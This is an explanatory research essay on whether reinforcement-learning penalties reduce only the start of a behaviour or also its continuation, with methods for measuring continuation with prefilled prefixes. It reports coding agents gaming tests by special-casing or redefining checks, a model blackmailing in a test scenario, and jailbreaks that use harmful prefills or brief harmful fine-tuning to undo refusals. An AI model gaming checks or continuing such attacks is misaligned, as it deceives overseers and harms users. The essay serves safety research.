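# Do penalties in reinforcement learning lower only the start of a behaviour, or also its continuation?

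## Starting a behaviour and carrying it on: two probabilities

Most large language models undergo reinforcement learning late in training. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and training then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers who want to rid a model of a habit, such as cheating on programming tasks, can penalize it by deducting points whenever they detect it. If the penalty works, the habit becomes rare.

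A behaviour can become rare because the model no longer starts it, or because the model still starts it occasionally but breaks off partway. The onset probability is the chance that the model starts the behaviour, given only the prompt. The continuation probability is the chance that the model continues the behaviour, given a text in which it has already started. Training can change one of these probabilities a lot while barely changing the other.

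"Onset" here always means the point in a single output where a behaviour starts. It does not mean the training step at which a model first picks up the behaviour, which researchers describe as the behaviour emerging.

### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A random draw picks one of them, the token joins the text, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a complete output y in answer to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, takes as the starting point for an analysis of safety training:

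P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is conditional on everything before it. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the model produces that exact output 36% of the time.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs tests, is asked to write a function that reports whether a number is prime. One of the tests is wrong and passes only if the function returns False for 7. The agent can point out the mistake, or it can add a line that returns False when the input is 7, which satisfies the test but breaks the function. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) use nearly the same example in *ImpossibleBench* and call the trick special casing.

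The example is mild but realistic. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, and OpenAI's models cheated mostly by special-casing the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents can easily hardcode test cases or edit the test files, and observed explicit cheating by the commercial coding agents OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On larger projects, *SpecBench* (2026) documents agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup table and skipped the real implementation.

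Suppose the agent has written a comment noting that the test wants False for 7 and, beneath it, `if x == 7:`. The special case has begun, but it isn't finished. Writing `return False` completes it. Writing `return True` would be correct code, and so would a remark that the test contradicts the specification followed by an ordinary implementation. Leaving the behaviour after it has begun, in either of these ways, is recovery. The text that already exists at this point is the prefix, and cutting the long product at the end of the prefix leaves two factors:

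P(special case) = P(onset) × P(continuation, given onset)

For one fixed prefix, this is the product rule of probability. A model can begin a special case in many wordings, so the onset probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings, and the continuation probability is an average across them, weighted by how often the model writes each one.

Both probabilities also depend on where we decide the behaviour starts, which could be at the comment, at the `if`, or several paragraphs earlier in the agent's reasoning. The probability of the complete behaviour is the same whichever point we choose, but a later point gives a lower onset probability and a higher continuation probability, because more of the agent's chances to back out come before it. A continuation probability is therefore hard to interpret without the prefix it was measured from.

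### When the total is zero

How far the two factors can come apart is easiest to see in an extreme case from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Their subject is a model that refuses harmful requests. Let x be such a request and h a harmful response to it, with first token h₁. Suppose that training sets the probability of h₁ to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest, given h₁, at 1. Then

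P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0

When this model generates every token itself, it never gives the harmful response. Training has not changed its probabilities after h₁, the first token of that response, and if h₁ is supplied some other way, the model completes the response with probability 1.

No real model exactly matches this limiting case, since a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, but the chat models that Qi and colleagues measured do tend towards it. They therefore want training to keep the probability of the remaining harmful text low after any number of harmful tokens, or at least after many, which is a stronger requirement than a low total probability.

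The same point holds in this invented example with less extreme numbers. Before training, the coding agent begins a special case in 20% of its outputs and finishes 90% of those it begins, so 18% of its outputs contain a finished special case. Training then cuts that share a hundredfold, to 0.18%.

| | Onset | Continuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Only onset falls | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
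| Only continuation falls | 20% | 0.9% | 0.18% |
| Both fall | 2% | 9% | 0.18% |

The three trained agents have equally good totals, but they would behave very differently if each took over a file where a colleague had left a special case half-written. The first would usually finish it, and the second almost never would.

### What a penalty does to the weights

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 3.0 points for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could also collect the points without solving the problem, by redefining `run_tests()`, the function that did the checking. A monitor checked answers for this cheat, and in some runs flagged answers lost reward as a penalty. The monitor was either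 a classifier applied to the model's internal activations or a second language model that read the answer. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts and was updated once on those 256 answers.

A penalty changes which kind of answer gets more reward on average. With a simulated monitor that labelled 90% of answers correctly, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and roughly 1.25 for attempting the actual problem.

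The rule that turns rewards into changes of the weights is the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.) The simplest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In the form that *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives, with a baseline, it reads

∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log P(y | x) ]

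J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. On the right, r(y) is the reward for an output y, b is a baseline, typically the average reward, ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely, and E is an average over outputs sampled from the model. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. A large enough penalty puts a special case below the baseline, so it becomes less likely.

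Taking the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, and the gradient splits in the same way. Cut at the end of the prefix, it becomes

∇ log P(y | x) = ∇ log P(prefix | x) + ∇ log P(continuation | x, prefix)

Both terms are multiplied by r(y) − b, because the reward applies to the whole output. Each penalised special case therefore pushes down the probabilities of both `if x == 7:` and `return False`. But the average covers only outputs the model wrote itself, so the second term provides training on special cases only from outputs where the model had already written the first part. This is one reason the penalty may lower the two probabilities unevenly.

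A penalty can also fail altogether. When Wong and colleagues penalised whatever an ordinary monitor flagged, most runs still ended in cheating, because the model learned to write cheats that the monitor missed. It makes sense to ask whether a penalty lowered the probability of starting or of continuing only if the behaviour became less common overall.

### The pull back towards the starting model

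Most training of this kind includes a second term, which holds the model near a fixed reference, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The full objective, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states it, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model P and the reference P₀:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = E[ log ( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ) ]

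The average is over outputs from the trained model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

There are two usual reasons to limit the divergence from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model trained only to maximise reward may exploit errors in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the reference model has a style worth keeping. In practice, the divergence is estimated token by token, as the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to each token. People sometimes call this term a "KL penalty", but here "penalty" on its own always means the deduction for a detected behaviour.

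Like the gradient, the divergence splits into two parts at the end of the prefix. It equals the divergence in whether the model begins, plus the probability that the trained model begins times the divergence in what it does next. If we treat starting and finishing as two yes-or-no choices and use natural logarithms, the divergence from the original agent for the invented agents in the table is about 0.21 if only onset falls, 0.45 if only continuation falls, and 0.19 if both fall.

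The middle figure is the highest because that agent still starts a special case in a fifth of its outputs and has to depart from its earlier behaviour every time. The other two are close, with the figure for the shared change slightly lower. So, at least for these numbers, the objective does not favour confining the change to onset. But whether training by small gradient steps reaches the shared solution depends on which situations come up during training.

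### Why sampling is not enough, and what prefilling adds

Counting the special cases in 1,000 fresh tasks after training would not distinguish the three trained agents in the table, since each would produce about two. Reading the outputs for abandoned attempts as well as finished ones helps with the agent that still starts often, because around 200 of its outputs would contain a start and nearly all of those would end in recovery. It hardly helps with the agent whose onset alone fell, which would start about two special cases in 1,000 outputs, too few to estimate how often it continues. Collecting 100 starts would take about 50,000 outputs. If onset has fallen to zero, ordinary sampling gives no information about continuation.

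A penalty that reduces the total to zero may have changed onset, continuation or both, and we can't tell which from the total alone. There is some reason to suspect that continuation stays high by default. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tendency of language models to extend whatever response they have already begun. This evidence is too weak to assume that continuation stays high, but it is a reason to measure it.

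An experimenter can measure how likely a language model is to continue a behaviour because the model computes next-token probabilities for any text, including text it would never have written. The experimenter can write the prefix and let the model continue from it, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives a harmless example in which the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the developer supplies the start of the reply. That text says that an AI has no favourite but would choose green if it had to, and it ends with "because". Claude continues from that word. Developers have also used prefilling for practical purposes, such as supplying an opening brace so that the model goes straight to the structured data.

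For the coding agent, the experimenter would supply the comment and `if x == 7:`, sample many continuations, and count how many finish the special case. The fraction that do estimates the continuation probability for that prefix, no matter how rarely the agent would write the prefix on its own.

Prefixes can also be used in training. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) work on mathematics problems that a model almost never solves from scratch. They give the model the opening of a correct solution and have it write the rest, so that some attempts succeed and can be reinforced. They aim to make good continuations more likely, but the method does not depend on the prefix being good.

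The practical obstacle is access to models that allow prefilling. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to its customers, but according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 does not support it, and a request that tries it on Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 returns an error. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model controls the text it continues from.

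## How to measure continuation with prefilled prefixes

To measure a penalty's effect on continuation, an experimenter needs two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the same training run, one from before the penalty and one from after. Both checkpoints then continue the same prefixes.

1. Save the two checkpoints. If the budget allows, train a third copy for equally long without the penalty, because further reinforcement learning changes a model in other ways too.
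2. Sample answers from each checkpoint with no prefix and count how many begin the behaviour. This gives the onset probability before and after.
3. Collect outputs that contain the behaviour and mark where it begins in each.
4. Cut every output at several lengths. For the coding agent, the cuts could fall after the comment, after `if x == 7:` and after `return`.
5. Sample continuations of every prefix from both checkpoints, with identical settings.
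6. Have a judge, either a person or another model, sort the continuations into finished, recovered and unclear, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.
7. Compare the change in onset with the change in continuation, separately for each length.

Qi and colleagues applied the middle steps to harmful requests. They had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo jailbroken to stop refusing answer 330 harmful instructions. They kept the first k tokens of each answer, had chat models continue from there, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

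The judge has to score only the text the model added. If it scores the prefix and continuation together, a long enough prefix counts as misconduct even when the model stops the misconduct in its first sentence. The sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, also affects the result. When the model is choosing between two tokens, a 90% probability at temperature 1 becomes 96% at temperature 0.7, so measurements should use the same temperature as the situation they are meant to describe.

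### Putting both changes on one scale

Percentages are a poor way to compare a rare event with a common one. The first trained agent in the earlier table starts a special case 0.2% of the time, down from 20%, a fall of about 20 percentage points. A fall in continuation from 90% to 70% is also 20 points, but it is a much smaller change in the agent's behaviour. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the fall in onset is 4.8 and the fall in continuation is only 1.4.

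Measuring continuation at only one checkpoint can't show whether the penalty changed it. Suppose the penalised agent finishes 90% of the special cases started in prefilled prefixes. If it also finished 90% before training, the penalty didn't change continuation. If it used to finish 99.9%, the log-odds have fallen by 4.7, about as much as for onset, so the penalty lowered both. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have recovered easily from these prefixes before training too.

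If the penalised checkpoint never starts the behaviour in 1,000 outputs, its log-odds of onset have no finite estimate, but the experimenter can still calculate an upper bound. With 95% confidence, the onset probability is at most about 0.3%. If it was 20% before the penalty, the log-odds have fallen by at least 4.4.

### Why natural starts are too rare

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in continuation from 90% to 80%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of starts needed from each checkpoint:

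n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

Without prefilling, collecting 196 starts would take 980 outputs before the penalty, when 20% of outputs contain a start. If the penalty lowers that rate to 0.2%, the penalised checkpoint would have to write 98,000. At 10,000 tokens per coding task, that is roughly a billion tokens for one comparison at one cut. With prefilling, 196 continuations per checkpoint are enough. Ideally, each comes from a different task, because even a hundred continuations of one prefix give little information about other prefixes.

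Real rates can be even lower. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of cheating at programming problems and measured how often it cheated during training. At the first checkpoint, the model produced 2 exploits in around 10,000 attempts. At that rate, collecting 196 exploits would take nearly a million attempts.

When a probability is far below one in n, the average over n samples is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that sampling therefore can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a far smaller one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a behaviour, then use the largest of those probabilities to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many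 queries. Such a forecast would help estimate the overall probability of a behaviour, but it doesn't separate the probability of starting from the probability of continuing.

### Whose text to use

The checkpoint from before the penalty is usually the best source of prefixes, since it still misbehaves often and the text is the model's own. Another model's text is useful when no available copy of the model misbehaves. Writing prefixes by hand gives the most control over their content, but the model might never produce anything like them, either before or after the penalty.

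EleutherAI's experiment shows how much the source of the prefixes can matter. To get prefixes that led towards cheating, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on cheating solutions without reasoning, then let it reason and kept the openings. They did the same with Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, and also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write suitable reasoning. The original GPT-OSS-20b, at its first checkpoint, then continued all three kinds of prefix.

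| Source of the prefix | Log-probability of 100 words | Exploits after 5 words | Exploits after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the same model | −145.9 | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned model of another family | −264.9 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, on request | −327.9 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The log-probability measures how natural the text is to the model that continues it, and values nearer zero mean more natural. After 100 words, the model cheated about twenty times as often on its relative's prefixes as on Claude's. Someone who had tested only Claude's text would have concluded that this model hardly ever continues the exploit. The comparison with Qwen is harder to interpret because Qwen's reasoning tended to reach the exploit late, and the researchers started those prefixes where the exploit appeared, leaving out the earlier reasoning.

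In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in foreign text. They tried to steer reasoning models away from blackmail in a scenario where a model can threaten to expose someone's private affair. Inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning changed the blackmail rate very little, whether the sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or were written by the same model in another context. The effects were much larger when they resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and in some cases this removed blackmail altogether. So a model's own text can still be unnatural if it was written in a different context.

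These insertions discouraged misconduct, whereas a continuation test inserts text that begins it. If models ignore inserted beginnings as readily as inserted doubts, prefixes they didn't write will make continuation look too low. A handwritten prefix can also make continuation look too high, because it may take the model further into the misconduct than the model would ever go on its own before reconsidering.

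Using the same prefixes for both checkpoints cancels a bias only if it affects them equally, and some evidence suggests it won't always. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy (its probability was spread over fewer possible next tokens) on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same questions. In OLMo-3 32B, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, this gap was essentially absent at first, appeared with supervised fine-tuning and widened after reinforcement learning. A later checkpoint may therefore be more affected by text it didn't write, regardless of what the penalty did.

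The pre-penalty model's outputs have this problem in a mild form, because they are somewhat unfamiliar to the penalised model. One check is to repeat the comparison with prefixes from a third model, which are unfamiliar to both. If the log-odds of continuation fall by a similar amount on both sets of prefixes, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the fall. A second check is to compare against the copy trained without a penalty, which has also had the extra reinforcement learning.

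OpenAI already holds prefixes fixed across models to estimate how often a new model will misbehave once released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it takes openings of conversations with an earlier model and has the candidate model write the next response. Those openings come from ordinary use, so the estimate covers misconduct in ordinary conversations. A continuation test needs openings in which the misconduct is already under way.

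### The starts that survive training

Even ideal prefixes from the old checkpoint may not resemble the few starts that the penalised model still makes. Suppose, in the invented example, that three quarters of the agent's special cases start openly, with a comment announcing the trick, and that the agent finishes 98% of these. The rest start tentatively and it finishes 66% of them, which makes the average 90%. A penalty then removes mostly open starts, perhaps because the monitor detects them more easily, and three quarters of the remaining starts are tentative. Continuation after natural starts drops to 74%, although the agent finishes each kind as often as before.

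With a fixed set of prefixes, the mix stays constant, so the measured continuation rate would correctly show no change. But the 74% is the figure to use for predicting how often the agent will finish what it starts on its own. A fixed set is therefore better for measuring the effect of training than for predicting behaviour in deployment.

EleutherAI has some direct evidence that natural and forced starts differ. The researchers searched the reasoning behind naturally occurring exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for 62.5% of the 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, compared with 16.7% of the 192 at a later one. The early exploits looked accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in cheating code, while the forced prefixes contained deliberate plans to cheat. This model was learning to cheat by imitation, so the experiment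 didn't test which starts remain after a penalty. The last ones to remain could plausibly also be those that look least like cheating.

In principle, the experimenter could correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to prefixes that the trained model is relatively likely to write. EleutherAI used it to estimate the total rate of exploits. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The supplied prefixes had missed the most common routes to an exploit, and reweighting can't account for routes that aren't in the sample. The estimates came close to the true rates only once exploits were common.

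Any natural starts the penalised checkpoint produces, even if only twenty, are worth collecting and reading beside the forced ones. If the model finishes 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the continuation rate runs from about 68% to 99%. That is too wide to detect most changes, but the texts may show that the forced prefixes don't resemble natural starts.

### When the model can tell

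A model might also abandon a behaviour because something in the prefix shows that the model didn't write the text. This would count as recovery in a continuation test, even though the model might have continued the behaviour if it had written the prefix itself.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect and resist prefilled text, using harmless preferences such as those between indie games and blockbusters. They kept questions that a model answered the same way in seven rewordings, then prefilled text arguing for the other option. A model detected the prefill if, when asked afterwards, it identified the text as not its own. It resisted if its final answer differed from the one the prefill led towards. When they altered its reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases and detected the change in about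 35%, with no false alarms on its own text. With the most effective prompting, detection rose to 95%.

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models (0.08). When another model rephrased the altered reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often, but their resistance didn't change consistently. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. This is fairly good news for continuation tests, since it suggests that a model can notice a foreign style without changing what it does next. It is unclear whether this carries over from preferences about games to misconduct, and Wang and colleagues say that their method can't fully separate the two causes of resistance.

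When asked about transcripts of serious misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the prefilled actions. This figure has no control because the researchers could not easily get the model to misbehave on its own, so they had no genuine transcripts for comparison. A training run with a penalty often provides genuine transcripts, because the earlier checkpoint misbehaves unprompted.

Other models detect prefills less often. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters after prefills that elicited harmful answers. None could reliably recognise the prefilling, and on average the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of the prefilled responses. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, found low awareness of prefilling in all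 four Claude models they tested. When Wang and colleagues told models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the alteration unprompted.

Some apparent self-recognition comes from carelessly prepared prefixes. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results. Prefixes should therefore match the model's normal format exactly. After each continuation, the experimenter can ask the checkpoint whether it wrote the prefix, and include prefixes it did write as a control. Warning the model beforehand is a bad idea, because it raised detection, resistance and false alarms. If the penalised checkpoint says it did not write many more of the prefixes than the old one does, some of its apparent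 recovery may be a reaction to the test.

### Which models still allow it

Outside researchers can run the full procedure on fewer and fewer commercial models. Besides the Claude models already mentioned, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview reject prefilled replies, according to Anthropic's developer page *Errors*. In a newer model, each block of reasoning is also tied to the conversation that produced it, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. If someone edits an earlier message, the interface can reject the request or drop the reasoning, so an outsider can't change the start of a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed.

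Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and eight of them had enough stable preferences to test. For closed models that didn't allow altered reasoning, they put an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply, which is not the same as altering the model's hidden reasoning. Another substitute is to invent a complete earlier reply and ask the model to continue, but the model then begins a new turn, where it can change course more easily than in the middle of a line of code. Outsiders also rarely have a checkpoint from before the penalty. For closed models, usually only the developer can make the comparison.

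### Measures other than a single continuation rate

Recovery can be measured at many depths, giving a curve. Young defines the underlying quantity as the expected harm of the finished output, given its first t tokens:

h(t) = E[ Harm(y) | y₁, …, y_t ]

The average is over continuations sampled from the model. If a continuation scores 1 when it finishes the special case and 0 otherwise, the share of sampled continuations that finish it estimates h(t), and the chance of recovery is 1 − h(t). Macar and colleagues measured this kind of curve for wrong answers. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and cut its reasoning after each sentence. They then moved the reasoning before the cut to a copy of the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations for each cut. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence.

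Anyone with access to token probabilities can also score fixed texts without sampling. One such score is the log-probability margin between continuing and refusing:

margin = log P(continuing text | x, prefix) − log P(refusing text | x, prefix)

For the coding agent after `return`, this could be as simple as comparing the probabilities of the tokens `False` and `True`. A single pass through the model gives the margin between them, which can reveal a change from 99.99% to 99.9% that would take thousands of samples to detect. The margin is harder to interpret for longer texts, because a model can continue or refuse in many ways and the margin covers only one wording of each. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities along 256 pairs of harmful answers and refusals, and treated values around 0.5 as high because part of the remaining probability goes to other wordings with the same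 meaning.

EleutherAI's results are another reason for caution, because the log-probability of sample exploits placed straight after the prompt was no better than guessing at predicting which kinds of cheating a model would learn. Estimates from sampled continuations of the related model's prefixes predicted this almost perfectly. The task was easy, since it mostly required distinguishing models trained to cheat from models that weren't, which makes the failure of the fixed texts more striking.

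The remaining measure is the KL divergence at each token of a fixed harmful text y:

D(t) = KL( P_after(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ‖ P_before(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Comparing two models' next-token distributions needs no judge and gives a value for every position. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from, so their values include the effects of all the training in between. To isolate the effect of a penalty, the model trained with it should be compared with the checkpoint from just before the penalty was applied.

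The divergence doesn't show whether training made the behaviour more or less likely, and a large value may mean only that the model now prefers different wording. A small value can also hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose that at each of 100 positions in a harmful text, the chance that the model begins to recover rises from 0.1% to 1%. The divergence for that choice is about 0.014 at each position, which would barely show on a graph, but the chance of getting through all 100 positions without recovering falls from 90% to 37%. A flat stretch of the graph is therefore a reason to sample continuations from that part of the text before concluding that training had no effect there.

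## Evidence that safety training changes mainly the first tokens

The best-known evidence that training can make a behaviour less likely to start, yet leave it likely to continue once started, comes from chat models that refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Qi and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT with their base models, which were trained to predict text but had no safety training. They concluded that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. Much of the later research builds on their experiments.

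### What a refusal opening does by itself

Llama-2 chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To measure how much such openings alone reduce harmful answers, Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with them. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

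Continuation can also be tested by starting the response with a refusal instead of a harmful answer. Base Llama's unsafe rate was 68.6% with no prefix, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. So even a model with no safety training will usually finish a refusal that has already started, presumably because refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into compliance halfway.

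Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. To test this, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Far into a harmful answer, the chat models' predictions were close to those of the base models, which had never learned to refuse.

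### Starting from harmful text

If safety training changes little beyond the opening, a harmful opening should often be enough to get a harmful answer. Llama-2 chat's unsafe rate was near zero without a prefix and 42.1% when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled. Longer prefixes raised the rate further, but by much less, to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

These rates describe only the trained model. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested base models before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The training data was a small set of ordinary conversations and 240 refusals. The tests measured unsafe answers on three sets of harmful requests, with and without the prefix "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:".

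| Model | Unsafe rate, no prefix | Unsafe rate, with prefix | Fall in log-odds, no prefix | Fall in log-odds, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% → 3.1% | 70.4% → 42.6% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 74.0% → 6.5% | 75.9% → 65.1% | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% → 2.0% | 59.6% → 41.3% | 4.2 | 0.7 |

Training also lowered the unsafe rate after the prefix, but by much less. For Llama, the odds of an unsafe answer fell about 65-fold without the prefix and about threefold with it. This comparison doesn't fully separate onset from continuation, because the rate without a prefix depends on both. The prefix also commits the model to answering but contains nothing harmful, so the model still has to write the first harmful word.

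Newer and larger models have the same weakness. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had a fine-tuned GPT model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then used openings of many lengths from these answers as prefixes for other models to continue. On one standard set of requests, a 25-token prefix reduced refusals from about 100% to below 10% in several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 took a longer prefix, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. These figures may understate recovery, because the researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". A model that wrote harmless filler, or refused after 60 tokens, would have counted as continuing. In a smaller test on 100 requests, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that longer harmful prefixes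 led to more unsafe answers.

Safety training can also fail later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of harmful text at a random point in a refusal. Llama-2 chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave unsafe answers more than 75% of the time, even though the refusal had often run for many tokens before the insertion. Whether the text has already turned harmful seems to matter much more here than how many tokens have gone by.

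*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides more evidence for this reading. It describes training a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, wherever it fell, and then faded. A coding agent might reach the equivalent point thousands of tokens into a task, so a graph of the first twenty tokens would miss the change.

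### Undoing refusals in six steps

Qi and colleagues also studied how fine-tuning removes safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per gradient step. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps amount to fewer than four passes through the 100 examples.

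The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, was highest on the first few tokens of the harmful answers. The gradients and the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model were also largest there. This is consistent with the model having kept most of its ability to continue a harmful answer and needing only to relearn how to start one.

Part of this pattern would probably appear in any model. Lyu and colleagues found that base models also gave much lower probabilities to the first few tokens of an answer than to later ones, for both refusals and harmful answers. The start of an answer is harder to predict, so a high loss there doesn't show, on its own, that safety training acted on those tokens.

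A second experiment tests the role of the first tokens more directly. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a constraint that multiplies the gradient at each token by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( β_t × [ log P_chat(y_t) − log P_new(y_t) ] )

Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the preceding tokens, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model gives a training token more probability than the chat model did. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When the new model gives a token ten times its old probability, the weight is about 0.02 at the third token and 0.89 at the thirtieth. The constraint therefore allows little change to the opening but lets the rest of the answer change almost freely.

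After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2 chat had an unsafe rate of 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. Gemma's rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama's unsafe rate to 23.4% without the constraint, but the rate was 3.2% with it, and the summaries were nearly as good.

Protecting the first five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals. But these rates come from answers that the model wrote from the beginning, so they are weak evidence about continuation. After training on 100 harmful answers with almost no constraint past the fifth token, a model might well continue a prefilled harmful answer more readily than before.

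### Tokens that the base model prefers

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, proposed a finer measure than KL divergence. They call a token "base-favored" at a given position if the base model gives it a higher probability than the chat model does:

B_t = { v : P_base(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) > P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) }

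For harmful requests with a prefix meant to get past the refusal, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 such tokens at each of the first few positions and about 35 from the fifteenth onwards. For harmless instructions, the counts were about 30 and 25. Over the first twenty tokens of an answer to a harmful request, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. The most frequent base-favored tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks. They interpret these results as a sign that safety training began to change the model's preferences but did not finish changing them at later positions.

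The counts support that interpretation less than they appear to. A token is base-favored if training lowered its probability, so a harmful word that training successfully suppressed also counts. Because token probabilities add up to 1, any two models that differ at a position will have some base-favored tokens there. The decline over positions also appears for harmless instructions, so part of it probably comes from turning a text predictor into a chat assistant. The researchers also say they compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which descends from a different base model.

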